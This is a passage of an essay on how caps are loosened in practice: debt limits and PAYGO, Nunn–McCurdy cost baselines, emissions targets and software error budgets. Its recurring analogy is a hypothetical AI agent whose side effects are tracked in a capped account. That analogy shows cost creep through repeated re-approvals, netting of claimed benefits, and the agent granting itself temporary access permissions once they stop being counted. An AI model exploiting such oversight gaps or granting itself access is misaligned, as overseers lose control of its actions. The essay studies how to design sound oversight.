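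Congress then raised the new caps repeatedly, including in 2015 (for the next two years), 2018 and 2019. CRFB put the eventual cost of the 2018 law at $418 billion over ten years and that of the 2019 law at $1.7 trillion. Together that is $2.1 trillion, about as much as the 2011 Act was supposed to save. The match is partly a coincidence, since the periods differ and the later figures include interest and assume that the higher spending continues. The Act still had an effect, because the cuts of its first years had already happened. The laws of 2015, 2018 and 2019 also suspended the debt limit, so Congress was raising the caps under the same kind of deadline that had led it to adopt them in 2011.

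Later deals have also had mixed effects on the deficit. The 2023 suspension came with official savings of about $1.5 trillion over a decade, but CRFB expected side agreements to reduce that to about $1 trillion. The 2025 raise came with a larger deficit. Its supporters passed it through reconciliation, which lets a simple majority of the Senate approve budget bills, so they did not need to offer the other party concessions. The deadline leads to concessions only if someone who wants savings can block the raise.

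A concession of this kind is often another cap. The head of engineering might raise the migration's cap from 60 to 90 points in return for a promise that the next job will stay under 40. When that job reaches 39, the head of engineering will again have to decide whether to enforce the cap.

### A rule that new laws must pay for themselves

The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act, or PAYGO, also came out of a debt-limit bargain, in a February 2010 law that raised the debt limit by $1.9 trillion. PAYGO avoids the debt limit's timing problem because it charges the costs of laws to the account when Congress passes them, years before most of the money is due.

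The rule covers taxes and mandatory spending, which is spending on programmes such as Medicare that pay for whoever qualifies without a yearly vote. Together, new laws in these areas must not increase the deficit. The cap is therefore zero, and a law that costs $40 billion needs $40 billion of savings to offset it. The budget holder, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), keeps the account on two scorecards, one covering the next five years and the other the next ten.

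CRS's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) gives an example. Suppose that the laws of one session add $10 billion to deficits over five years and $40 billion over ten. OMB spreads each total evenly:

- five-year scorecard: $10 billion ÷ 5 = $2 billion in each year
- ten-year scorecard: $40 billion ÷ 10 = $4 billion in each year

The longer scorecard matters here because three-quarters of the cost comes after the fifth year. With only the five-year scorecard, Congress could hide costs by postponing them. OMB adds the new entries to the balances from earlier sessions, so a law can affect the account for up to a decade.

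After each session, OMB checks the balances on both scorecards for the coming budget year. If either shows a net cost, the president must order a sequestration, a set of across-the-board cuts to mandatory programmes, large enough to remove the larger balance. In the example, that means $4 billion of cuts. If Congress passed nothing else, the same entry would require another $4 billion of cuts each following year until the total reached $40 billion.

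In practice the cuts could not recover a large sum, because the Act protects most spending. Social Security and aid to people on low incomes are exempt, and Medicare cuts are capped at 4%. Becker's Hospital Review's *CBO report warns of nearly $500B in potential Medicare cuts* describes an August 2025 estimate by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget figures for Congress. CBO calculated that the Act would require $415 billion of cuts in 2026, but only about $45 billion could come from Medicare and about $120 billion from the other eligible programmes. Even if OMB had cut every eligible dollar, it would have reached only about 40% of the required amount.

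OMB also cannot refuse a charge. It records a law's charge only after the president has signed the law, so Congress can exceed the cap by any amount. Only the cuts enforce the cap, and they come after the session ends, so Congress has months to cancel them.

### Seventeen trillion dollars

No president has ordered cuts under the Act. According to CRS, Congress excluded or removed a total of $17.07 trillion from the ten-year scorecard between 2010 and 2025.

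| How the cost left the account | Ten-year scorecard | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The 2010 Act exempted certain existing policies | $0.36 trillion | 2% |
| Congress declared an emergency | $2.04 trillion | 12% |
| A later law excluded the cost | $7.83 trillion | 46% |
| A later law cleared the balance | $6.85 trillion | 40% |

In total, 82 measures each kept all or part of a law's cost off the scorecards. Exceptions that Congress wrote into the original Act accounted for 14% of the excluded costs. Congress excluded the other 86% by passing new provisions when the costs arose.

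Five laws cleared existing balances, but three had little effect. The 2018 law removed a credit of $55 billion, which tightened the cap under the test used earlier. Laws in 2019 and 2020 cleared $8 billion and $40 billion. Congress then cleared $2.42 trillion at the end of the 2024 session and $4.44 trillion a year later. The $2.42 trillion, which Congress had previously postponed, came largely from the American Rescue Plan, a 2021 pandemic relief law.

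The $17.07 trillion does not measure what the rule would have saved. If Congress had enforced it, some of these laws would have included savings and others would never have passed. About half of the total comes from the tax laws of 2012 and 2025, which mostly extended existing tax cuts. PAYGO counts an extension as a new cost if the cuts would otherwise have expired, and not everyone accepts this method.

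PAYGO may also have some effect that this total doesn't capture. CRFB's *Congress to Wipe $3.4 Trillion from PAYGO Scorecard* argues that the rule has stopped many costly bills before anyone considered them. This is hard to check, because bills that nobody introduces leave no record. The 2025 scorecard is consistent with the claim. One law accounted for 99.8% of that year's net ten-year cost, and all the others added about $8 billion. But many of those laws dealt with minor matters and would probably have been cheap anyway.

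### From entry to zero in 2025

OMB began 2025 with zero on both scorecards because Congress had just cleared them. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which became law in July, contained no exclusion from PAYGO. CRS (2025) had explained in June that such a clause could count as extraneous under reconciliation rules. Congress would need a separate bill to avoid the PAYGO cuts.

CBO (2025) noted in August that whenever the scorecards had shown a balance, later legislation had reduced or removed the need for cuts. Anyone planning for 2026 could therefore reasonably have ignored the $415 billion.

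The other bill was a funding law that Congress passed in November to end a government shutdown. Under section 8001(d), the balances on the scorecards "shall be zero". The clause included no amount. Representative Thomas Massie submitted an amendment to remove it, but the House had not scheduled a vote on the amendment. CRFB noted that Congress could have paid for a year's reprieve, for instance by restoring the top income tax rate to 39.6% on incomes above $1 million.

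OMB's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* shows both the entries and their removal. The year's laws had a net cost of $2.65 trillion on the five-year scorecard and $4.44 trillion on the ten-year one. OMB spread these totals evenly, entering $529 billion a year on the first scorecard and $444 billion a year on the second, then subtracted the same amounts on the next line. Because of the clause, both scorecards showed zero and no cuts were due. Otherwise, the larger figure would have required $529 billion of cuts in 2026, more than CBO had estimated.

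OMB disputed that the July law had a cost. In a footnote, it argued that the law should be compared with a future in which the 2017 tax cuts continued, and that by this standard the law saved $1.4 trillion. The choice of baseline changes the estimate by $5.8 trillion. But the 2010 Act prescribes the baseline, so OMB had to record the cost despite its objection.

### Penalties that are never applied

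Whoever sets a cap will let its penalty take effect only if cancelling the penalty would hurt them more. The debt limit fails this test because a default would be a catastrophe and avoiding it takes only an awkward vote. PAYGO's cuts would be far less harmful than a default, but cancelling them does members of Congress almost no political harm. In November 2025, a member who objected to the clause cancelling the cuts would have had to vote against reopening the government.

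Making the penalties harsher would therefore help neither cap, because Congress would only have more reason to cancel them. The debt limit needs a consequence that Congress could accept. PAYGO needs cuts that programmes could survive, and cancelling those cuts should take more than a clause in an unrelated bill, perhaps a supermajority vote, as a later section discusses.

Automatic cuts can stay in effect for a long time. OMB ordered separate cuts for 2026 under a provision that dates from the Budget Control Act, according to the same report that explains why no PAYGO cuts were due. These cuts are much milder than the PAYGO cuts would have been, which may be why Congress has let them continue for so long.

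One advantage of the debt limit over PAYGO is that people notice when it changes. Newspapers report the headroom, and economists forecast the X-date months ahead. The PAYGO clause that cleared $4.44 trillion contained no figure, so a reader would have had to look up the scorecards to learn the amount. If a company lets anyone clear an AI agent's drift account, the order should at least state how many points it removes.

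A company can also choose its penalty more freely than Congress can, because the party that sets the cap is not the one that does the work. If going over 60 points meant abandoning the migration, the head of engineering would cancel that penalty, as Congress does. Suppose instead that from the sixtieth point the agent needed a person's approval for every action outside the plan. The agent would lose most of its latitude, but the reviews would take up only a few hours of someone's time at the company, so the head of engineering would have little reason to waive the rule. The total could still rise, since the reviewer could approve every request, but the company could realistically apply the rule every time.

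## Moving the baseline: cost limits on US weapons programmes

The US Department of Defense could once loosen the cost limits on its weapons programmes more easily than Congress can loosen its own budget caps, which requires a new law. The cost limits are percentages above an earlier estimate, called the baseline, so the department could stay within them by adopting a newer, higher estimate as the baseline. In 2006 Congress made this much harder by requiring that costs also be compared with the first estimate.

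### A limit on cost growth

The Nunn–McCurdy Act of 1982 is named after Senator Sam Nunn and Representative David McCurdy, who acted after the costs of the Black Hawk helicopter, the Patriot missile and other weapons had risen sharply. According to CRS's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2016), the Act's supporters expected publicity to force the Pentagon to control costs. Senator John Tower was less hopeful, and in the debate on an earlier version he compared reporting an overrun afterwards to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks".

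The law limits unit cost. The broader of its two measures adds up the cost of development, procurement and construction and divides it by the number of weapons. After removing inflation, the department compares the result with two baselines. The original baseline normally dates from Milestone B, the decision to begin full development, and the current baseline is the latest one approved. The U.S. Code's *Cost growth definitions* sets these thresholds, and crossing either one in a row is enough for a breach:

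| Breach | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% |
| Critical | 25% | 50% |

After a significant breach, the department must send Congress a report. After a critical breach, the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Defense to end the programme unless the secretary certifies, within 60 days of the report's due date, that it should continue. If Congress doesn't receive the required documents, the department can't commit money to the programme's major contracts.

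The Department of Defense lists five conditions for certification. The programme must be essential to national security, and there must be no acceptable cheaper alternative. The new cost estimate must be reasonable, the programme must matter more than the programmes whose funding will be cut to pay for it, and its managers must be able to control its costs. A programme can meet all five conditions even if no one would have started it at the new price. Money already spent therefore does not affect the decision, as in the sunk-cost model.

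### Starting again from a newer estimate

Before 2006, the law compared costs only with the current baseline. The Department of Defense acknowledges that programmes could avoid reporting a breach by adopting a new baseline shortly before they reached the 15% mark. Suppose an aircraft had a baseline of $100 million and its cost reached $114 million. If the department made $114 million the new baseline, the cost could rise to about $131 million before anyone had to tell Congress.

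The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2006 added the comparison with the original baseline. The U.S. Code now fixes that baseline "without adjustment or revision", and the department can replace it only after a critical breach. According to CRS, the change immediately put eleven programmes that had not been in breach under the old rules into significant breach.

Congress also reset the baseline for the programmes with the largest overruns. If a programme was already more than 50% above its original baseline when the law took effect, its current baseline became its original one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Resetting the Baseline* reported that the F-22A fighter and the Global Hawk drone were both more than 50% above their first estimates, but that this did not count as a breach. The Joint Strike Fighter, which was between 30% and 50% over, did not qualify for a reset. However, Congress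 required later reports on programmes with reset baselines to show both the first estimate and its replacement.

The current baseline is still useful because a programme that is 40% above its original estimate will probably stay there, and only a newer estimate can show whether its costs have started rising again. The department may adopt a new baseline at a milestone review, for example, or after a fully funded restructuring. Its policy forbids changing the baseline to avoid a breach, but an official's motive is hard to prove. Anyone with the original and current figures can still check growth since the original baseline.

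### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is the nuclear missile the US Air Force is developing to replace the 50-year-old Minuteman III. The original estimate was $78 billion, according to The Washington Times (2026). In January 2024 the Air Force notified Congress of a critical breach and initially put the overrun at 37%, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. After a six-month review, the estimate rose to $140.9 billion, 81% above the September 2020 Milestone B estimate.

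The programme covers 659 missiles, and the estimates are in 2020 dollars, according to the Arms Control Association's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review*. The estimated cost per missile therefore rose from about $118 million to $214 million. Most of the increase came from the launch sites and their conversion, for which the Air Force had hoped to reuse much of what it already had.

William LaPlante, the under secretary of defense for acquisition, led the review of the overrun, certified in July 2024 that the programme should continue, and had authority over its milestone approvals. He then withdrew the Milestone B approval and ordered the Air Force to restructure the programme.

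GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026) reports that the withdrawal also cancelled Sentinel's baselines. The Air Force has been slow to replace them. In February 2026, officials planned to document the new cost at a second Milestone B at the end of the year, according to Defense One's *Cost estimate for new Sentinel ICBM plan won’t arrive until year’s end* (2026). In April, a Pentagon general promised in testimony that the estimate would be ready by the summer (Salem, *Sentinel cost estimate to be provided this summer*, 2026). It was still not ready in September, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*. Builders had meanwhile begun pouring concrete for new command centres. The programme, which had an 81% overrun, had gone more than two years without an approved baseline against which to measure further overruns.

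Because the breach was critical, the department can treat the next baseline as the original one. If that baseline were $141 billion, in the same dollars and for the same number of missiles, the original and current baselines would be equal, and the next critical breach would come at 25% growth, or $176 billion. If the department later adopted a current baseline of $170 billion at a milestone review, the cost could approach $211 billion, 2.7 times the 2020 estimate, before reaching the limit of 50% growth over the original baseline.

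Any later breach report must still state the cost given in the programme's first report to Congress, but growth since that estimate would no longer trigger anything.

This rule gives the department a reason to set the new estimate high once a critical breach is certain, because every extra billion in the next baseline lets costs rise further before another breach. The Pentagon's cost-assessment office has to find the estimate reasonable, which limits padding, but a high estimate can still be reasonable.

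### How many programmes ended

CRS counts 24 critical breaches between 2007 and 2015 and names three that were followed by cancellation: the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter, the VH-71 presidential helicopter and a set of radios for military vehicles. It names no cancellation after the other 21, although the department may have ended some of those programmes later for other reasons. Two of the 24 breaches were in the Remote Minehunting System, which continued after its first in 2009 and had another in 2015.

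Since 2009, the law has presumed that a programme will end after a critical breach, but one official can overturn that presumption by certifying the programme. The watchdog group POGO concludes that the mechanism isn't working. The number of cancellations is an imperfect test of this, because some programmes deserved to continue and the threat of a breach may have made managers more careful. Breaches of both kinds fell from about six a year in 2007–2010 to about two a year in 2011–2015, but few analysts credit the Act, and tighter budgets and fewer new programmes could also explain the drop.

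The timing of breaches also favours continuing a programme. Of the 37 breaches of either kind, 20 came after the weapon had entered production, when the department had already paid for much of the development. Once a manager suspects a critical breach, up to 255 days can pass before the secretary certifies the programme.

### Four re-approvals of 10%

An AI agent's plan can move away from its original baseline in the same way. Suppose the approved plan for the database migration takes the database offline for 100 hours in total. As problems come up, the agent proposes revised plans, and a supervisor approves any revision that adds no more than 10% to the offline time in the latest version.

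| Plan | Hours offline | Growth over latest plan | Growth over original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | – | – |
| First revision | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| Second revision | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| Third revision | 133.1 | 10% | 33.1% |
| Fourth revision | 146.4 | 10% | 46.4% |

The supervisor has followed the rule every time, and the database is offline for 46% longer than the company first agreed. If the agent is also allowed to run 10% over the fourth revision, the total can reach 161 hours.

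If n revisions each raise the current figure by a share r, they multiply the original by (1 + r)ⁿ. A stricter limit on each revision therefore helps only if the agent can't request revisions more often. Eight revisions of 5% add 48%, slightly more than the 46% added by four revisions of 10%.

A second account, measured from the first plan, fixes this. The auditor keeps a copy of that plan where neither the agent nor the supervisor can replace it, and compares every revision with it. If the company allows 30% growth over the original, the auditor refuses the third revision, even though it adds only 10% to the second. Under the pre-2006 law, a weapons programme with the same history would not have had to report a breach. Under the present law, the third revision would be a significant breach, and a fifth 10% increase would be a critical one.

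Compounding works differently if the limit applies to the steps in a plan. Suppose each of four revisions replaces 10% of the steps. If every revision replaces different original steps, 40% of the original plan is gone. If each revision picks steps at random, some will already have been replaced, and the expected loss is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The auditor can't work out the actual loss from the percentages alone and has to compare the latest plan with the first one, step by step.

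### When a new baseline is justified

A programme can breach its cost limit because the task itself changes. The Department of Defense originally planned to buy 24,000 Small Diameter Bombs, then decided that it needed only 12,600. The price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but fixed costs such as development were now spread over about half as many bombs. As a result, the law's broader measure of unit cost rose 17% above the baseline set for the larger order, which counted as a significant breach.

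In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2012, Congress made an exception for critical breaches caused mainly by a change in quantity. According to CRS, the programme can keep its milestone approval if its unit cost would not have grown by more than 5% over the current baseline or 10% over the original without the change. The department must also not have changed the quantity because of rising costs, delays or trouble meeting the requirements.

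The second condition matters because managers can redefine a task to hide an overrun. The Marine Corps reportedly cut its planned purchase of AH-1Z attack helicopters from 105 to 58 to avoid a critical breach.

Sentinel is a harder case. *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) reports that the Air Force decided in 2025 to build 450 new silos instead of refurbishing the old ones, and that it may buy land for as many as 120 of them. This is a different construction job, and the 2020 baseline is a poor guide to managing it. But the purpose is still to replace the Minuteman force, and the Air Force changed its method partly to control costs. The fiscal 2012 exception covers only quantities, so it doesn't apply here, but by its standard the change would not excuse the overrun. A new current baseline makes sense for Sentinel, but the comparison with the 2020 baseline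 should still count.

In the migration, the job would genuinely change if the company bought a competitor and had to add its customers. Suppose the original plan allowed 100 hours offline to move 200 tables, and there are now 300 similar tables. At the original rate, the larger job justifies a baseline of 150 hours. If the revised plan is for 190 hours, the auditor should record the extra 40 as growth of 27%, because making 190 the new baseline would hide it.

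If the agent instead asks for 150 hours because the original 200 tables are harder to move than expected, the task is the same. The head of engineering may still grant the hours, but the original baseline should stay at 100 hours.

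## Changing the period or what counts: emissions targets

A government struggling to meet a climate target can keep the number and the baseline but add up emissions over a longer period or change which emissions count. Scotland, Germany and the European Union have made four such changes since 2024. Scotland raised the permitted total when it lengthened the period, though it could have lengthened the period without raising the total. Germany, and the EU in a rule for carmakers, kept the total but relaxed where or when the cuts must be made. The EU's 2040 target allows credits from abroad, which makes the total uncertain.

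### How averaging postpones the cut

Suppose a country's emissions are capped at 100 units a year for three years, and it emits 110, 110 and 80. It breaks the cap in the first two years. If the government replaces the annual caps with a single three-year cap of 300, the same emissions comply because they total 300.

The three-year total hasn't grown. But after two years the country has used 220 units and has 80 left, so it must cut emissions by 27% in one year. The annual caps would have required a 9% cut at the start. A government that didn't manage 9% in the first year is unlikely to manage 27% in the third, and will probably ask for a longer period.

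A longer period makes the last year harder still. If the country emits 110 units in every year but the last of an n-year period, the allowance for the last year is

100n − 110(n − 1) = 110 − 10n

That is 80 for three years, 50 for six and nothing at all for eleven.

There is also a good case for averaging emissions over several years. Emissions rise in cold winters and fall in mild ones, so a country whose policies put it exactly on target would still miss about half its annual targets by chance. If random swings move each year's emissions by about 5 units, they move a five-year average by only 5/√5, or about 2.2. A missed five-year budget is therefore better evidence that policy has failed, but it can come up to four years later than a missed annual target.

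### Three years for carmakers

EU law limits the average carbon dioxide that a manufacturer's new cars emit per kilometre. Each manufacturer previously had to meet its target every year or pay a penalty. The European Union's *Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2025) replaced the annual checks for 2025, 2026 and 2027 with a single check after 2027. The Commission will compare each manufacturer's average over the three years with the average of its three annual targets, giving more weight to years in which it registered more cars. For any given sales, the total permitted over the three years is the same as before.

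The European Parliament approved the change in May, four months into 2025, so no manufacturer had yet missed that year's target. Lawmakers acted on a request from "stakeholders" for more flexibility. The Parliament's press release, *CO2 emissions*, reports a vote of 458 to 101 and describes the change as support for an industry facing rapid technological change and growing competition.

In newmobility.news' *EU Parliament gives the nod on softened EU CO2 targets (Update)* (2025), Peter Mock, European director of the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, called the change a setback. Battery-electric cars had reached 17% of new registrations by April 2025, and manufacturers had announced cheaper electric models for 2026 to 2029, which ICCT (2025) took as evidence that they were preparing for the 2030 target.

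The amendment also gives manufacturers until the end of 2027 to form pools for 2025 and 2026, by which time they will know how far over the limit they were. A pool is a group of manufacturers whose cars count as one fleet, so a company over its limit can comply by pooling with a cleaner one.

Lawmakers called the averaging a "one-off flexibility" in the text of the law. In late 2025, with two years of the averaging period left, the European Commission proposed another multi-year check for 2030 to 2032, which it describes as "banking & borrowing". The same proposal would lower the emissions cut required of new cars by 2035 from 100% to 90%, according to a Council of the EU paper.

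In November 2026 the Parliament's environment committee backed a cut of only 87.5% (Blenkinsop, *European lawmakers push to weaken car CO2 emissions targets*, 2026). New cars could still emit an eighth of the 2021 reference level. Manufacturers could offset up to 7.5 percentage points of that by using low-carbon steel made in the EU (The Brussels Times, *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure*, 2026). The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, and national governments are still working out their position. The first averaging period did not change the total, but within a year the Commission had proposed a second period and a weaker target.

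### Scotland's five-year budgets

In 2019 the Scottish Parliament set a target of cutting emissions to 75% below their baseline, roughly the 1990 level, by 2030. Kerr explains how it chose that figure in *Climate Change (Emissions Reduction Targets)(Scotland) Bill*, a briefing for the Parliament. The Climate Change Committee, the government's independent adviser, had recommended 70%. Labour and the Liberal Democrats proposed 75%, the Greens 80%, and the government accepted 75%. Annual targets then followed a straight line from the 2020 target to the 2030 one.

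Scotland missed nine of its 13 annual emissions targets between 2010 and 2022. In 2022 its emissions were 50% below the baseline, against a target of 53.8%. In March 2024 the Climate Change Committee concluded that Scotland could no longer meet its 2030 target. To meet it, emissions outside electricity, aviation and shipping would have had to fall nine times as fast as they had over the previous nine years.

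Under the existing law, ministers could lower the target by regulation only if the committee advised it on the basis of climate science or international reporting practice. They could not lower it because it was too hard to reach. The Parliament therefore passed a new Act in November 2024, which replaced the annual and interim targets with five-year carbon budgets from 2026. The 2045 target date for net zero did not change.

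The Scottish Government's *Climate Change (Scotland) Act 2009 (Scottish Carbon Budgets) Amendment Regulations 2025* gives the new budgets as average yearly emissions. The middle column shows the averages that the old targets imply if cuts rise in straight lines from 48.5% in 2020 to 75% in 2030, 90% in 2040 and 100% in 2045.

| Period | Average under old targets (% of baseline) | New budget (% of baseline) |
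|---|---|---|
| 2026–2030 | 30.3 | 43 |
| 2031–2035 | 20.5 | 31 |
| 2036–2040 | 13 | 20 |
| 2041–2045 | 4 | 6 |

Over the 20 years to 2045, the old path allowed Scotland to emit about 3.4 times its baseline year's emissions. The new budgets allow exactly 5 times, or 47% more, although both paths end at net zero. Changes in how statisticians measure emissions could explain part of the gap. In 2023, after one such change, ministers lowered the target for 2020 from a 56% cut to a 48.5% cut.

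The Scottish government thus changed the period and the level together, for different reasons. The committee supported five-year budgets because weather and other chance events make annual results hard to interpret. But the first five-year budget could have been set at an average of 30.3%. It was set at 43% because Scotland could no longer cut emissions fast enough. The new levels match the committee's advice, so they are not arbitrary, but describing the reform only as a move from annual to five-year targets leaves out the larger change, which was to the level.

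The government will still report emissions every year, but will judge them against a target only when each five-year period ends. Oxfam Scotland warned in *New climate law a depressing distraction from delivery* (2024) that dropping the yearly targets must not reduce scrutiny.

### One limit for all of Germany's sectors

Germany's climate law used to set binding yearly emissions limits for each sector of the economy. The environment ministry (BMUV) chart *Das neue Klimaschutzgesetz* shows the limit for transport falling from 150 million tonnes in 2020 to 85 million in 2030. The main legal consequence of exceeding a limit was that the responsible ministry had to propose emergency measures. Transport had exceeded its limit for several years in a row.

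The 2024 amendment keeps the sector amounts, but only for monitoring. According to a government bill published by the Bundestag, the German parliament, the binding yearly amounts now cover all sectors together, and the government tests them against projections. Marczinzik writes in *Zusammenfassung des Klimaschutzberichts 2024 der Bundesregierung* that what matters is the sum of emissions from 2021 to 2030, and that the government must take further action only after an excess in two consecutive years.

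The parties in the governing coalition defended the change differently. The pro-business FDP argued in *Das Klimaschutzgesetz wird marktwirtschaftlicher* (2024) that abolishing the yearly sector targets ruled out driving bans. The Greens (Bündnis 90/Die Grünen, 2024) told their members of parliament that the climate targets were unchanged and that the new law would not allow one more gram of carbon dioxide than the old one.

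The Greens were right about the permitted total, but actual emissions can still be higher under a joint limit than under separate ones. Suppose energy has a limit of 60 and emits 45, while transport has a limit of 40 and emits 50, for a total of 95. Under separate limits, transport must cut its emissions to 40, which lowers the total to 85. Under a joint limit of 100, neither sector has to cut emissions, and the total stays at 95.

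A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever sector emits it, so over a single decade it makes sense to cut emissions where doing so is cheapest. But German law requires the whole economy to reach net zero by 2045. If transport relies on the energy sector's cuts until 2030, it will have to make larger cuts in the years left.

Using projections makes enforcement less certain. When the Bundestag passed the amendment, *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Bundes-Klimaschutzgesetzes* (2024), it also adopted a resolution noting that projections showed Germany on course for its targets and welcoming a law that was forward-looking rather than backward-looking. A forward-looking rule can prompt action before a limit is broken, but it can also delay action if the projections are too optimistic, because a sector over its limit today may be projected to comply in 2030. The environmental group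 Deutsche Umwelthilfe (2024) filed a constitutional complaint arguing that the new accounting leads governments to put off cuts.

### Credits from abroad

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/667* (2026) sets a target of cutting net emissions to 90% below their 1990 level by 2040. From 2036, international credits may provide up to 5 of those percentage points. An international credit represents an emissions cut in another country, such as the early closure of a coal plant, that the EU pays for and counts as its own. If the EU uses all 5 points, emissions within the EU need to fall by only 85%.

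The EU had no earlier binding target for 2040, so it did not loosen an existing cap. The natural comparison is with the 90% cut that the Commission recommended in February 2024. Compared with a 90% cut made entirely within the EU, the credits let the EU emit 15% of its 1990 level in 2040 instead of 10%, which is half as much again. The share allowed from credits grew during negotiations, and the final deal set it two percentage points higher than an earlier proposal, according to the European Parliament (2025). The regulation describes the credits as a cost-efficient way to meet the target that also supports other countries. T&E's *Ambitious Car CO2 standards more important than ever*, from a group that campaigns for cleaner transport, calls the result an 85% target.

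Whether the world's emissions rise depends on the quality of the credits. If a share q of the credited cuts is real and additional, the EU's 2040 emissions after subtracting the genuine cuts are

10 + 5(1 − q)

as a percentage of the 1990 level. That is 10 if every credit is good, 12 if 60% are, and 15 if none are. A credit is worthless if the coal plant was going to close anyway, if a forest planted for the credit later burns down, or if the host country counts the same cut toward its own target. The regulation calls for safeguards against all three problems, but the details are still missing. In November 2026 the research institute behind Öko-Institut's *International credits and post-2030 national climate targets* expected the Commission to propose them by early 2027.

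The Commission can also propose lowering the 2040 target if forests and soils absorb less carbon than planned, by up to the size of the shortfall. It must report on progress every two years from March 2027, and may attach proposals for new legislation. Because the target applies to a single year, it doesn't fix how much the EU emits before then. In the same regulation, lawmakers postponed carbon pricing for buildings and road transport until 2028.

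### Carrying a surplus forward

A country can also finish a period with some of its budget unused and carry the surplus forward, adding it to the next budget. Suppose two successive budgets are 100 each and the country uses 85 of the first. Its total over both periods can reach 200 if it carries the remaining 15 forward, but only 185 if it doesn't.

The United Kingdom has had five-year carbon budgets since its Climate Change Act of 2008. Kerr reports that emissions in the third budget period, from 2018 to 2022, were 15% under the limit. That surplus equals about nine months of permitted emissions. The Climate Change Committee advised against carrying it forward, because it came largely from the pandemic and from slower economic growth than assumed in the models. In May 2024 the government confirmed that it would not use the surplus. Scotland's new system has no provision for carrying anything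 over.

The best argument for letting countries carry forward unused emissions allowances is that they have a reason to use up any allowance they would otherwise lose. A country gains nothing under its own emissions budgets by closing a coal plant a year early if it is already on course to meet the current one. Letting it keep the surplus would reward the early closure.

But a surplus caused by a recession or a pandemic doesn't come from anyone's effort to cut emissions. It mainly shows that the budget was looser than the cap-setter intended. The cap-setter can estimate how much of a surplus arose this way by rerunning the original forecast with actual economic growth, and then cancel that part.

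Carrying forward unused emissions is especially risky when governments also ask for relief after bad luck. Suppose emissions are equally likely to be 90 or 110 in each period, against a cap of 100. If the government saves each surplus of 10 and uses it later, each good period eventually adds 100. If lawmakers also excuse each excess of 10, each bad period adds 110. Emissions then average 105 over the long run, although the cap is still officially 100.

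### Feasibility and credibility

Governments have a strong argument for changing a target that has become impossible to meet, because it can leave them with no workable plan. According to Kerr, the Climate Change Committee told the Scottish Parliament that the 2030 target had probably been delaying real action. Ministers were legally required to publish a plan that met the target, but no credible plan could, so they never published the draft due in November 2023.

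But the government's own delays were part of the reason the target became impossible. The Climate Change Committee blamed continued delays to the climate plan and further slippage in promised policies in *Scotland’s 2030 climate goals are no longer credible* (2024). Anyone responsible for meeting a cap can make it infeasible by doing little for long enough, and then truthfully report that it can't be met. The committee's advice was sound in 2024, but if such advice always leads to a higher budget, the next government has less reason to start early.

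Critics also worry about companies that took the old targets seriously. Suppose one carmaker spends heavily to meet its 2025 target and a competitor waits. Once the EU allows averaging, the competitor can put off its spending for two years, and may no longer need to pay the first company to pool emissions with it. Both then have reason to expect the next target to be relaxed, just as people in Kydland and Prescott's example build houses on a flood plain because they expect the government to protect them. T&E argues that since the EU weakened its 2040 target, the EU's car standards have become more important for giving businesses a clear direction. The Parliament's environment committee has since voted to weaken those standards too.

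It is hard to tell how much investment such changes deter, because carmakers also alter their plans in response to factors such as Chinese competition and battery prices. Averaging and repeated target cuts raise the most concern because companies can anticipate them. Companies cannot anticipate a pandemic, so relief after one does less damage to credibility.

### The same changes in an agent's account

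In the database migration, averaging corresponds to a longer accounting window, such as one limit of 60 drift points over six weeks instead of 10 points each week. If the agent uses 12 points a week, it runs out after five weeks and has none left for the sixth, when it has to switch customers over to the new database and refusing more points would be most disruptive.

A limit on borrowing would keep most of the benefit of averaging. The auditor could require that the total at the end of week k never exceeds 10k + 5. An agent that uses 12 points a week would have used 24 after two weeks, just under the limit of 25. In the third week it could use only 11, which leaves 25 points for the last three weeks. One difficult week would not stop the job, but the agent could not leave the whole correction until the final week.

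Netting, the counterpart of an outside credit, means subtracting claimed benefits from the total. Suppose the agent has used 54 of its 60 points, but reports that it also removed thousands of duplicate records and values that work at 15 points. If the auditor accepts this, the account falls to 39, and the agent can make departures worth 75 points in total before it reaches the cap. The tests for climate credits also apply here. A later step in the plan might have removed the duplicates anyway, the duplicates might return with the next import, or another team might have claimed the same improvement.

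Even a genuine benefit may not make up for the departure. Avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide abroad offsets a tonne emitted at home, but tidying a customer list doesn't replace a backup check that the agent skipped. The auditor should therefore deduct points only after confirming that the agent has reversed the departure itself, for instance by completing the check.

The head of engineering could also drop a category of side effect. Suppose that 12 of the 54 points came from temporary access permissions that the agent gave itself, and these no longer count. The account falls to 42 and the headroom triples from 6 points to 18. Under the old rules, the total could now reach 72 even without new permissions, and it has no upper limit because new permissions add no points to the account. Even an agent that isn't trying to evade the cap will tend to rely more on permissions if it looks for the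 way to finish the job that uses the fewest points.

If the company has good reason to stop counting temporary permissions toward the limit, it should still record them, just as Germany still monitors each sector's emissions. The auditor can then calculate the total under the old rules and notice if the agent starts giving itself far more access than before.

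## Loosening a reliability target: error budgets

Software companies cap how often a service may fail, and they are sometimes right to loosen the cap because it can be stricter than users need. Meeting such a strict target takes engineers away from work that users would value more. Google has published guidance on when to relax a target and when to fix the service instead. England's health service has also relaxed a target for emergency department waiting times, but with much weaker evidence that the old target was too strict.

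### How a target becomes a budget

A service level objective is a target for a service's reliability, such as answering 99.9% of requests successfully. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter of *The Site Reliability Workbook*, defines the error budget as 100% minus this target. If a service with a 99.9% target receives 3 million requests in four weeks, the budget allows 3,000 failures. An outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half the budget.

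A company can also count the budget in time. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the permitted failure is

- at 99.9%: 0.001 × 43,200 = 43.2 minutes
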